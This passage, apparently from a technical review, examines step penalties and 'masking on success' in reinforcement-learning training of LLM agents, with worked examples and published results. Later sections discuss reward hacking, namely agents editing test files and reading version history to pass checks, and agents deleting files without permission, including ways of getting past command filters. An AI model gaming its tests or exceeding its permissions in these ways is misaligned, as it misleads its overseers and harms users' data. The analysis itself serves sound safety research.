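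Chance can also hide the benefit of a step. Suppose a group has four attempts with the search from the first example and four without it. In 29.3% of such groups, the attempts with the search have the lower average return, even though searching is the better choice. Masking lowers this share only slightly, to 28.7%, because the cause is usually an unlucky run of failures, and failed attempts keep their penalties. With 16 attempts of each kind, the share without masking falls to about 11%. These errors also tend to cancel out over many groups, so they slow learning more than they misdirect it.

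*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), on models that can run Python code while solving mathematics problems, has a remedy for comparisons based on few attempts. It compares the average reward of attempts that used the tool with that of attempts that answered directly, then multiplies the difference by

n / (n + η)

where n is the number of attempts in the smaller set and η controls how cautious the correction is. If η were 2, a comparison that rests on one attempt would count for a third of its value, and one that rests on four would count for two-thirds. The result adjusts the advantage of the tokens with which the model chooses between calling the tool and answering.

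### Blame in failed episodes

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* is mainly about failed episodes, where masking penalties on success has no effect. Its models get a reward only for the final answer, so there are no step penalties to mask. When the answer is wrong, even a repair that worked gets a negative advantage.

Models often retry after a failed tool call. At the end of training, a 3-billion-parameter model called the tool again on the next turn after 89.4% of failed first calls, but after only 11.9% of successful ones. All four models tested on mathematics also retried more often in wrong attempts than in correct ones, and each retry in a wrong attempt adds another action that training discourages.

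The paper derives when this adds up to a negative signal against tool calls as a whole. Add the advantages of all tool-call tokens in a group and divide by N, the number of tokens the model wrote. The result is

C = (Mσ / N) × (m₊ − m₋)

where M is the number of turns, σ is the standard deviation of the reward counted over turns, and m₊ and m₋ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and wrong attempts. C is negative exactly when wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn.

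Suppose three attempts are correct and take two turns each, with 50 tool-call tokens per turn. A fourth is wrong and takes four turns, with 100 tool-call tokens per turn. This version of GRPO counts each reward once per turn, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.82 and the wrong one has −1.22. Summed over tool-call tokens, the advantages total about +245 for the three correct attempts and −490 for the wrong one. The negative total is twice as large, even though three of the four attempts succeeded.

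During training of the 3-billion-parameter model, the total was negative in 404 of 500 batches, largely because training averaged over all tokens, which gives long attempts more weight. With equal weight on each attempt, the total would have been negative in 8.2% of the same batches.

Accuracy rose to 38.95% at step 200 and then fell to 26.64% at step 500, below the 35% of a reference model without tools. The model called the tool about as often, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from an average of 69.4% in the first 200 steps to 48.4% in the remaining 300. These results are consistent with misassigned credit damaging the model's tool use, but causation could also run the other way, since a model that gets worse at writing calls will make more retries in its wrong attempts.

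The paper's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), gives stronger evidence. When the average advantage of a group's tool-call tokens is negative, TACA adds the same amount to each token's advantage to bring the average to zero. It also uses the comparison between tool use and direct answers, and trains the model to reproduce tool calls from earlier correct attempts. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 28.6% with GRPO, 33.2% with TACA, and 30.3% with TACA minus the correction to the average.

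So the correction seems to help, although each version had only one training run. But it doesn't identify the good repairs. In the example above, it adds 0.35 to every tool-call token, so a successful repair in the wrong attempt still gets −0.87, the same as the failed call before it.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, try to spare only the good steps. They train agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia, again with no step penalties. They count a search as probably correct if every document it returned also appeared in a correct attempt at the same question. By that measure, 43.97% of a 7-billion-parameter model's intermediate steps with negative advantages were probably correct. Such steps were more common in early rounds, where later mistakes can easily obscure a useful search.

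Their method, CalibAdv, gives each search a score c, the share of its documents that correct attempts also found. It then reduces a negative advantage A to

A × (1 − c)

and leaves positive advantages unchanged. Each search returns three documents. If A is −0.9 and two of the three also appeared in correct attempts, the new advantage is −0.3. A search that largely repeats an earlier one gets a score of zero, so the agent can't escape blame by asking the same thing again. If no attempt in the group is correct enough, every score is zero and the full blame remains.

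The score is a reasonable but imprecise guide to whether a step is helpful. A language model judged 100 sampled steps at each score and found 17% helpful at 0, 39% at 1/3, 59% at 2/3 and 83% at 1. Human judges found 89% helpful at a score of 1.

Adding this correction raised the average F1 score across seven question sets from 52.6 to 56.3. F1 here measures the word overlap between the given and correct answers. The full method, which also strengthens positive advantages on final answers to match the negative ones, reached 56.7. When Wu and colleagues instead halved every negative advantage on intermediate steps, the score was 55.1. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from shrinking negative advantages on intermediate steps in general, and choosing which steps to spare adds less.

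Masking on success would change nothing in either of these training set-ups, because neither has step penalties. If designers added them, masking would keep the penalties only in failed episodes, where many good steps are already blamed for the outcome.

### Which reward changes leave the best policy unchanged

Even if masking corrects some blame, it may change what the agent is learning to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe in this respect. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and reward each move from s to the next situation s′ with

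F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever the potentials are, the best policy stays the same. This is called potential-based reward shaping.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* give the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each move has a reward of −1. If each move towards the goal also adds 3, going forward and back totals 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect reward forever without arriving. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle circled its starting point. If the extra reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, moving back subtracts an extra 3. The round trip then totals −2, the same as with no extra reward.

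With γ set to 1, the extra rewards over an episode add up to the last potential minus the first, because the potentials in between cancel. The agent can't influence the first potential, but it may influence where the episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the last potential therefore has to be zero, or the extra rewards could change which policy is best.

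Step penalties can meet this condition if the program adds them all back at the last step, whether or not the agent succeeded. The potential is then minus the total penalties so far. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that a potential may depend on the history of the episode in this way. The best policy is therefore the same as with the outcome reward alone.

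Masking on success removes penalties only from successful episodes, so it has no such guarantee. Two pairs of routes show what can change. In each, the direct route has no penalties and the messy one has penalties of 0.2.

| Route | Chance of success | Outcome reward only | Penalties always count | Masking on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, direct | 0.90 | **0.90** | **0.90** | 0.90 |
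| Easy task, messy | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.75 | **0.94** |
| Hard task, direct | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| Hard task, messy | 0.52 | **0.52** | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Masking favours the messy route on the easy task, as the outcome reward does, and the direct route on the hard task, as ordinary penalties do. The best policy under masking can therefore differ from the best policy under either alternative. One exception is when every attempt incurs the same total penalty C. The masked return is then S(R + C) − C, which only rescales the outcome reward and shifts it by a constant, so the best policy is the same as under the outcome reward.

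*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the problem, any change that isn't potential-based, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy look best in some problem. This doesn't make masking wrong. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because with a final potential of zero and a reward only at the goal, all attempts that miss the goal have the same return. Giving failed attempts different returns can speed up learning, as it may have done for DRIM.

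Another option is to fade out the extra rewards during training, as the algorithm described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) does. By the end, only the original reward determines which policy is best. The agent could then learn from step penalties early on without a lasting change to its goal. Fading would be a poor choice for penalties that enforce outcome-neutral rules, because the original reward doesn't cover those rules.

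The theorem is about which policy has the highest return, not what a particular training program will learn. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalisation among the features of modern training that complicate such guarantees, and GRPO normalises rewards within every group.

Masking also makes returns harder to predict, which matters for methods that learn a value function. An ordinary penalty is final once the agent has taken the step. A masked one depends on the final check, which may come dozens of steps later. If an agent has run up penalties of C, will incur no more and has a chance p of success, the expected masked return of the episode is

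pR − (1 − p)C = p(R + C) − C

Any error in the estimate of p is therefore multiplied by R + C instead of R. With R at 1 and C at 0.3, overestimating the chance of success by 0.1 makes the value 0.13 too high instead of 0.1.

If the program applies the penalties at the end of a failed episode, the value function must also account for those pending. Two agents may have the same files and the same 0.7 chance of success, but if one has pending penalties of 0.3 and the other has none, their expected returns are 0.61 and 0.70. A value function that takes the whole episode as input can count failed tool calls, but it may be unable to identify which steps a separate judge has penalised.

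## Do step penalties stop agents from exploring and recovering?

A penalty that assigns credit correctly can still do harm if it keeps an agent from trying things. An agent that never makes a doubtful search can't learn which doubtful searches are useful. Supporters of masking expect step penalties to discourage exploration, and some experiments support that expectation. In others, agents trained with penalties explored more and recovered better. Most of these experiments compare penalties in every episode with no penalties, so they don't test whether cancelling penalties after a success would help.

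### Guessing in a knowledge base

The best evidence from language-model agents for the supporters' worry comes from *KnowCoder-A1*, which trains a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from a knowledge base, a store of facts that links people, places and other things by named relations. The agent can search for relations or run queries. The normal reward is at most 1 and depends only on the answer and its format. A side experiment subtracted 0.2 each time the agent used a relation or type that hadn't appeared in earlier results, or ran a query that timed out after 300 seconds. The total penalty was capped at 0.5.

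Training has two phases. One version applied the penalties in both phases, and another applied them only in the second. The table gives F1 scores on three sets of questions. F1 here measures how well the agent's list of answers matches the correct list.

| Penalties | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both phases | 71.5 | 64.9 | 73.0 |
| In the second phase only | 73.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
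| None | 77.2 | 68.3 | 80.5 |

The penalties lowered the score on every set and did more damage when they applied from the start. *KnowCoder-A1* hypothesizes that this happened because the penalties discouraged exploratory episodes too early, which interfered with learning by trial and error. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly warns that strong tool penalties early in training may produce models that avoid tools.

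The scoring suggests a more specific reason. The penalties favoured cautious, incomplete answers, especially in the first phase, where accuracy counts more than completeness. Suppose a question has two correct answers. In the first phase, an agent that finds only one of them scores 0.93, while an agent that finds both after guessing one relation scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In the second phase, finding only one scores 0.77, so finding both still scores higher after one guess and falls behind only after two.

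Masking would fix this example, because the full answer would keep its whole reward. But no version cancelled penalties only in successful episodes, so the experiment supports removing penalties altogether rather than masking them. There are also no figures on how much the penalised models explored, so the hypothesis remains untested. Without penalties, invalid tool calls still became less common during training, so the model didn't need a penalty to learn to avoid many of them.

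### When staying put costs nothing

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen report that a much smaller penalty caused a complete collapse. They trained six types of small neural network from scratch, five with memory and one without. In one environment, MysteryPath, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same, so each fall reveals where the path doesn't go. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, and success earns a reward of 1.

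The penalty was 1/128 for each step off the path. It leaves the best policy unchanged, because an agent can avoid falling. Some versions also had an exploration bonus, a small reward for observations that are new in the episode. These are success rates averaged over ten runs, with one of the two bonuses tested:

| Network | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty and bonus | Bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
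| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No network succeeded with the penalty alone. The agents almost stopped falling and spent all 128 steps wandering over known safe tiles. The bonus restored exploration in every network that could remember the path.

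An agent on a safe tile can stay there and earn zero for the rest of the episode with no risk of a penalty. Exploring is better than staying only if the expected reward for success exceeds the expected penalties. The two are equal at about 19 falls per episode for an agent that succeeds in 15% of its episodes, and at about one fall for an agent that succeeds in 1%. Early in training, an agent falls often and almost never succeeds, so it learns to stay put before it learns the path.

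Masking on success would hardly help, because failed episodes would keep their penalties. If successes and failures involve equally many falls, the break-even point for the agent with 15% success rises only from 19 falls to about 23. For the agent with 1% success, it barely moves. More generally, let p be the chance of success, R the reward for it and C the total penalty. Exploring beats doing nothing under ordinary penalties if

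p > C / R

and under masking if

p > C / (R + C)

With a success reward R of 1 and a penalty C of 0.2, masking lowers the required chance of success from 20% to about 17%. With C at 1, the required chance falls from 100% to 50%. Masking therefore encourages exploration mainly when the penalties are large, and even then the agent needs a fair chance of success.

Malegaonkar and colleagues tried a matched penalty in a second environment, where the agent has to look at an object near the start, remember it and choose the right branch at a distant junction. Three of the networks with memory stayed at about 0.50, the level of a random guess. The other two fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and from 0.86 to 0.79, well within the variation between runs. Their explanation is that this environment has no equivalent penalty-free state where the agent can settle. But it also differs in that a blind guess at the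 junction succeeds half the time, which gives even an agent early in training a good reason to go there.

Rewards, like penalties, can make familiar territory too attractive to an agent. When the team instead gave a tiny reward for re-entering known tiles in MysteryPath, the networks with memory succeeded in only 2% to 7% of episodes.

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) includes MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and receives a penalty of 1 at every step until it reaches the goal. Sitting still is penalized as much as trying something, and with this penalty exploration was no longer the main limit on learning.

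A language model starts with far more ability than these networks, so it is usually more likely to succeed. But it can still learn to do nothing if the penalties outweigh the reward it expects, as in the inaction trap that Li and Shi produced.

### Penalising steps that show nothing new

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a penalty to encourage exploration in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on household tasks in ALFWorld and on shopping in WebShop. The penalty was 1/40 of the reward for success for each step whose result had already appeared word for word in the episode, and it applied whether or not the episode succeeded.

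In ALFWorld, every action that can't work in the current situation returns the same message, "Nothing happens." The first such failure isn't penalized because the message is new, but every later one is, even if the agent tried a different action. Dupty and colleagues argue that this teaches the model an action's preconditions, or what must be true before it can work. The agent can't avoid the penalty by doing nothing, because staying put produces the same results again.

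To isolate the penalty, they trained one version with it and one without, using the same settings and random seed. After 100 training steps, they tested both on 128 episodes in familiar scenes and 128 in new ones:

| Measure | Familiar, no penalty | Familiar, penalty | New, no penalty | New, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Different locations visited | 4.7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
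| Target object found | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Failed actions after the first, per episode | 9.9 | 4.7 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Failures followed by a workable action | 47.2% | 59.9% | 50.8% | 64.2% |

The penalised agent explored more widely and was more likely to follow a failure with an action that could work, which is the opposite of what supporters of masking would predict. In one new scene, both agents picked up the mug they had to cool. The agent trained without the penalty then kept trying to go where it already was, and 31 of its 50 steps returned "Nothing happens." The penalised agent finished in eight steps.

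The penalised version also explored more widely before it took the lead in success. By training step 50, it was getting 21.6 different results per episode, compared with 14.7 for the other version, while both succeeded in about 21% of training episodes. This order makes it more plausible that exploration caused the gain in success, but each version had only one run.

The evidence on recovery is less consistent for fully trained agents. Dupty and colleagues compared their penalised agent with one trained by GiGPO without the penalty. In familiar scenes, the penalised agent followed a failure with a workable action 92.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the unpenalised agent. In new scenes, the penalised agent did so less often, at 64.6% compared with 78.1%. Both agents failed so rarely by then that each rate is based on a few dozen actions.

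A penalty of 1/10 of the success reward destabilised training, and one of 1/100 made no difference. After 100 training steps, the version without the penalty took about 38 steps per episode in familiar scenes, and about 59% of those steps repeated an earlier result. At 1/40 of the success reward per repeat, the penalties in an episode would total a little over half that reward. At 1/10 they would total more than twice the reward, and at 1/100 about a fifth of it.

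Word-for-word matching is an imperfect test of whether the agent learned anything from a step. In the ten-step example, the typo and the empty search would both avoid a penalty, because each returns a new message. A second empty search for a different function name would incur a penalty if the tool returned the same message, even though it also narrows down where the bug can be.

### Less credit for failed steps in a success

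Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, also use the environment's messages, but they multiply each step's return by a weight instead of subtracting a penalty. With their best settings, the weight is

w = 1 + 0.4 × (1.5f + 0.8h)

where f is 1 if the message shows progress, such as "you open", −1 if it shows failure, and 0 if it is unclear. The history term h is −1 if the last few messages all showed failure, −0.5 if none showed progress, and 0 otherwise. A step that makes progress has its return multiplied by 1.6, and an isolated failure by 0.4. A run of failures would bring the weight down to 0.08, but the program doesn't let it fall below a minimum of 0.2 or 0.3.

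This method reduces the credit for failed steps by multiplying their return. If the agent earns a reward only for success, the return in a failed episode is zero and multiplying it changes nothing, so the method lowers credit only in successful episodes. Masking on success does the reverse, removing penalties in those episodes. The penalties didn't seem to hold the agent back. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method reached a 95.3% success rate on ALFWorld, compared with 92.0% for HGPO, which it builds on.

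The reason for the gain is unclear because the method also gives extra credit for progress. The score was 91.0% without the history term and 91.4% without the feedback term, so neither term helped alone. Doubling the history term's weight from 0.8 to 1.6 lowered the score to 89.9%, which suggests this correction can be too strong. The baseline is also uncertain because Huo and colleagues list identical HGPO results for this model and a 7-billion-parameter one.

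Step penalties made little difference to how many box-pushing puzzles an agent solved in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The agent was a 7-billion-parameter model that received the puzzle as an image and could make mistakes it couldn't undo. It solved 85.9% of puzzles when trained on the outcome reward alone and 87.5% when training also used the game's own step penalties. It solved 93.0% when trained with step rewards from a second model, which learned by comparing good and bad episodes.

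These are single runs, so the 1.6-point gain from the raw penalties could be chance. The comparison also removes the penalties from all episodes, not only successful ones. Liu and colleagues don't give the size of the penalties, but they normalise step rewards across all the steps in a group. Any penalty that is the same for every step therefore cancels out, which may be why the penalties had so little effect.

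### Training recovery directly

Masking penalties only in successful episodes means that repairs in failed episodes are still penalized, a problem that *When Credit Turns Against Tools* addresses. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to recover from a mistake without rewarding the mistake itself. When a coding agent's change fails the tests, the program restores the original code and lets the agent try again, with the failed change and the test results in its context. Each attempt's reward depends only on its own result, so a failure followed by a success earns 0 and then 1. Giving both attempts a reward of 1 because the second one worked would reinforce the change that failed.

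The training program also gives a fixed advantage of −5, several times the size of a typical GRPO advantage, to any message with an invalid tool call or malformed reasoning, whatever the outcome. The 4-billion-parameter model still got better at recovering. On 500 real software issues, it fixed 11.6% of its initial failures on a second attempt before reinforcement learning, 15.7% after ordinary GRPO and 19.0% after training with second attempts. These figures show that a model can learn to recover despite a heavy penalty for invalid calls, but they don't measure the penalty's effect, because ordinary GRPO used it too.

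### What makes a penalty harmful

Whether step penalties help or harm an agent depends more on their total over an episode, relative to what the agent can expect to earn by trying, than on the size of each one. A penalty of 1/128 of the success reward stopped all progress in MysteryPath, while a larger one, 1/40, helped in ALFWorld.

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) penalises errors in successes and failures alike, but keeps the total penalty in an episode below the difference in reward between success and failure, so a success with many errors still scores above a failure. The model diagnoses its own errors after each episode, and the program estimates how strongly each type of error is associated with failure. A type that isn't associated with failure isn't penalised, so designers don't have to decide in advance which errors are harmless.

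With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method succeeded in 91.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO from the same starting model. On questions that the agent answers by searching, the method scored 43.8% and GiGPO scored 46.5%. The penalties seem to have helped in the longer tasks but may have hurt in the search tasks.

The size of the penalties probably matters less than whether the agent can avoid them by doing nothing. Some designers try to prevent this. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* combines its penalty for failed tool calls with a penalty of 0.1 for quitting before a minimum number of calls. *Long-MDR* applies an idling penalty to unsuccessful episodes that stop after very few calls. Wang and colleagues' validity score is zero for an episode with no tool calls, the same as for one in which every call fails.

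The harmful penalties also discouraged steps that could teach the agent something. A fall in MysteryPath gives information about the path, and a query with a guessed relation can show whether the guess was right. A repeated result in ALFWorld usually adds no new information. In the ten-step example, this is a reason not to penalise the first empty search, but it doesn't apply when the agent runs the same search again.

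Other methods leave room for exploration in similar ways. *AutoTIR* (2025) penalises incorrect tool use, except on open-ended requests where it is unclear whether the model needs a tool. Removing the penalty lowered performance, especially on answering questions that require several facts and following instructions. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises tool calls only beyond a budget, which is six calls for a task that needs four. Removing that penalty lowered the combined score on three sets of tasks by about 9 points.

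An episode's final outcome doesn't show whether a penalty is too large, whether the agent can avoid it by doing nothing, or whether the penalised step was informative. Masking penalties when the episode succeeds therefore addresses these problems only indirectly.

### The missing three-way test

To test whether masking protects exploration, researchers would have to train the same model on the same tasks with penalties in every episode, with penalties only in failed episodes, and with no penalties. No published study appears to have done this.

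The existing comparisons cover only parts of that test. *KnowCoder-A1* and Dupty et al. both compared penalties in every episode with no penalties, and got opposite results. The image-search model DRIM did better with a penalty only in failed episodes than with no penalty. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) subtracted 0.05 per tool call only when the final answer was correct. Models with 7 and 32 billion parameters made fewer calls than with the outcome reward alone, without losing accuracy. These studies used different tasks and penalised different things, so their results can't show which rule is best.

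The effect of masking would also depend on how often the model succeeds during training, because masking cancels penalties only in successful episodes. In the ALFWorld experiment, the penalised version succeeded in about 11% of training episodes by step 25 and 49% by step 100. Masking would therefore have had the least effect early on, while the model was still learning how the environment worked.

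The knowledge-base task might suit the test better. The model there already had F1 scores above 50 on all three question sets before reinforcement learning, so masking could affect many episodes from the start. But the task's reward gives partial credit for incomplete answers, so researchers would first have to decide which answers count as a success. They would also need to measure how many different queries the agent tries and how often it recovers from a failed one, because a higher final score alone wouldn't show that masking had protected exploration.

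## What masking teaches an agent about harmful steps

Forgiving failed searches and mistyped commands may help an agent explore, but masking on success forgives harmful steps on the same terms. The masked return is the ordinary return with the penalties of a successful episode added back:

S·R − (1 − S)·C = (S·R − C) + S·C

Averaged over many episodes, the extra term S·C is the total penalty expected from successful episodes. Training on the masked return doesn't favor a clean success over a harmful one, because both score R. It favors the harmful route if that route succeeds more often.

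Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 when its bug fix passes the tests, and it can attempt the fix in two ways. The shortcut deletes a data file without permission, which brings a penalty of 0.5. The clean route leaves the file alone but passes the tests slightly less often.

| Route | Chance of success | Ordinary return | Masked return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.95 | 0.45 | **0.925** |
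| Clean | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.90 |

Under masking, the penalty applies only to the 5% of shortcut attempts that fail. It lowers the shortcut's expected return by 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 the shortcut gains by succeeding more often.

If the shortcut succeeds with probability p and the clean route with probability q, the penalty deters the shortcut without masking when

C > R(p − q)

and with masking when

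C > R(p − q) / (1 − p)

In the example, the penalty has to exceed 0.05 without masking and 1.0, the full reward for success, with masking. The problem arises only when breaking a rule makes success more likely, but Li and Shi expect that to happen often.

### The penalty fades as the agent improves

Under masking, the expected penalty for the shortcut is (1 − p)·C, so it shrinks as the agent becomes more competent. The table keeps the penalty at 0.5 and the shortcut's lead at five percentage points:

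| Shortcut succeeds | Clean route succeeds | Expected penalty, masked | Penalty needed to deter, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0.225 | 0.11 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.025 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 94% | 0.005 | 5.00 |

Without masking, the expected penalty is 0.5 and the penalty needed to deter the shortcut is 0.05 in every row. With masking, a penalty of 0.5 deters the shortcut until its success rate passes 90%, after which the agent prefers the shortcut. Developers who tested the agent halfway through training could see it avoid the shortcut and wrongly conclude that it had learned the rule. If the shortcut always succeeds, no masked penalty is large enough to deter it.

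The effect is weaker if the clean route's success rate catches up as the agent improves. If the harmful route succeeds 99% of the time and the clean route 98%, the penalty needed is 1.0 rather than 5.0.

### A violation makes passing worth more

Under masking, an agent that has incurred a penalty of C gains R + C by passing rather than failing, because it earns the reward R and avoids the penalty. A violation therefore strengthens the agent's incentive to pass by any means, including a second violation.

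Suppose the agent has deleted the file, incurring a penalty of 0.5, and now has a 60% chance of passing. Editing the test file would raise that chance to 90% but incur another penalty of 0.5. Under the ordinary return, the edit changes the expected return by 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it isn't worth making. Under masking, the edit adds 0.40 to the expected return. It would add only 0.25 without the earlier deletion, so the first violation makes the second more attractive.

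If stopping counts as a failure, masking also strengthens the agent's incentive to continue rather than stop and report the deletion. Stopping lowers its expected return by 0.6 without masking and by 0.9 with it.

Coding agents have ways to act on such a motive. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, lists shortcuts that agents took before its developers added defences. Agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%, and read the project's version history, where a fix may be visible, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. These figures don't come from a comparison of masked and unmasked penalties.

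The incentives described here are derived from the masked return, and no published study appears to have measured them in agents trained with masking. An agent that never tries the shortcut during training won't learn to prefer it.

### Forgiving errors but not violations

Supporters of masking can reply that they never meant to forgive harm. They could split the penalties into E, for errors and exploration, and V, for rule violations, and mask only the first:

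S·R − (1 − S)·E − V

In the ten-step example, E is 0.2 for the typo and the empty search, and V is 0.1 for the deletion. The tests pass, so the return is 0.9. In the shortcut example, the penalty needed falls back to 0.05. This keeps most of what supporters want from masking and removes the incentive to do harm, as long as the training program classifies each penalty correctly.

*Long-MDR* splits its penalties this way, but they are for waste rather than harm. When the answer is correct, it keeps only the penalty for repeated searches. It doesn't compare this split with a version that treats all penalties alike, so its benefit is unknown.

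The program can penalise the deletion only if it detects that the file is gone and that the agent had no permission to remove it. A penalty for failed tool calls misses the deletion, and a filter that looks for deletion commands may miss it too. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They point out that an agent blocked from using rm, the usual command, can still delete files with unlink, find -delete, Python's os.remove and many others. In 52 of the reports, a filter checked only the text of a command and missed what the command did.

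Comparing the files before and after each command is more reliable. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that records the changes each command makes and holds them back until the user approves them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents used the record to notice and undo the damage. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task. A training program could use the same record, but it would also need a list of what the agent was allowed to change.

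Some steps belong to both classes. In one of the reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" without escaping the character, which also stands for the user's home directory, so it deleted the whole directory. If the program classified steps by their cause, this would count as a typing error and masking would remove its penalty. The program therefore has to classify steps by their effects. A language model could make that judgment, but Li and Shi warn that an agent can learn to game a learned judge of compliance.

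Gao and colleagues' mask on faulty steps could keep training from reinforcing the deletion directly, but it would need the same detector.

### Putting the rules into the success check

Designers can also count an episode as a success only if it completes the task without breaking a rule. A harmful episode then fails, and masking leaves its penalties in place. In the shortcut example, an episode that takes the shortcut always fails, so its masked return is −0.5, and the clean route would have a higher return even if the penalty were zero. In the ten-step example, a final check that compared the data files with a copy from the start would detect the deletion. The episode would fail with a return of −0.3, which includes the penalties for the typo and the empty search.

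*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) gives some evidence for improving the check instead of adding penalties. It studies reward hacking, in which an agent passes the tests through a loophole without solving the problem. When the training set-up repaired the evaluation environment, the rate of reward hacking fell from 36.9% to 0.06%, and the share of new tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Penalties based on the same detector did less well, as did another kind of masking, which masks whole suspicious attempts during training.

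A final check can't detect a violation that leaves no trace in the final state, such as a phone call at midnight or a password sent to a stranger. The agent may also be able to change the check. *LEGO-RL* guards against this by withholding the tests until grading and reversing any edits to them.

Failing every episode that breaks a rule can also leave too little to learn from. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested this with a model that plans routes for cars. The benchmark score falls to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, goes the wrong way or ignores a traffic light. GRPO training with that score as the reward lowered the model's average on real scenes from 0.651 to 0.612. They attribute the drop to lost information, since an attempt with one violation gets the same zero as an attempt with several.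 Setting a separate limit on how often the model could break each of the main rules raised the average to 0.774.

### Giving harm its own limit

Limits of this kind belong to a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximises its task reward while keeping expected harm below a set level:

maximise J(reward), subject to J(harm) ≤ d

J(harm) could be the share of episodes with an unauthorised deletion, and d the highest share that the designers will accept. The usual way to solve the problem is to put a price on harm, called a *multiplier* and written λ, and maximise

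J(reward) − λ·(J(harm) − d)

After each round of training, the program updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J(harm) − d))

where η sets how fast the price moves. The price rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below, like the weight on cost in *SafeDojo*. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints in deep learning, describes the change as turning fixed penalty coefficients into multipliers that adapt during training.

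In the shortcut example, the penalty would rise until it passed 0.05, and the shortcut would then no longer be worthwhile. The designers wouldn't need to know either success rate in advance. But harm has to count towards the limit in successful episodes too. If the program masked it there, only the 5% of shortcut attempts that fail would count. With a limit of 1%, the agent could then take the shortcut in 20% of its episodes and still comply.

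Girgis and colleagues set limits of 1% each on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving the wrong way. On real scenes, the share of plans that stayed in the drivable area rose from 78.9% to 92.8%, still well short of the 99% that the limit requires. They normalised the reward and each type of violation separately before applying the multipliers. When they combined the reward and violations before normalising, GRPO's normalisation changed the effective weights and the share reached only 88.7%. Separate normalisation discards the size of a fixed penalty, but that matters less here because the multiplier keeps adjusting.

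The limit applies to an average, which is a poor fit for irreversible harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the agent may break the limit while the multiplier is still adapting. Even after training, *Physical AI* (2026) notes, a limit on expected cost can't certify that any single action is safe. A 1% limit on unauthorised deletions still permits one in every hundred episodes, and the user may have no backup of that file. Zhong and colleagues found that the loss was at least partly permanent in 40% of the cases where they could tell. Deletions that the program fails to detect also don't count towards the limit.

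An agent can also comply on average by behaving well on some tasks and badly on others. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, describe this problem for agents with a limited budget of steps, tool calls or tokens. An agent could exceed tight budgets and compensate by staying well under generous ones, so Lamb and colleagues learn a separate penalty weight for each budget.

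### Ending or failing the episode at the violation

A stricter response is to prevent later success from making up for a serious violation. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) does this by giving every remaining step a fixed reward of zero or less once the agent breaks a safety rule. In the ten-step example, the penalties before the deletion total 0.2. If every step from the deletion onwards gets zero, the episode's return is −0.2 even though the tests pass.

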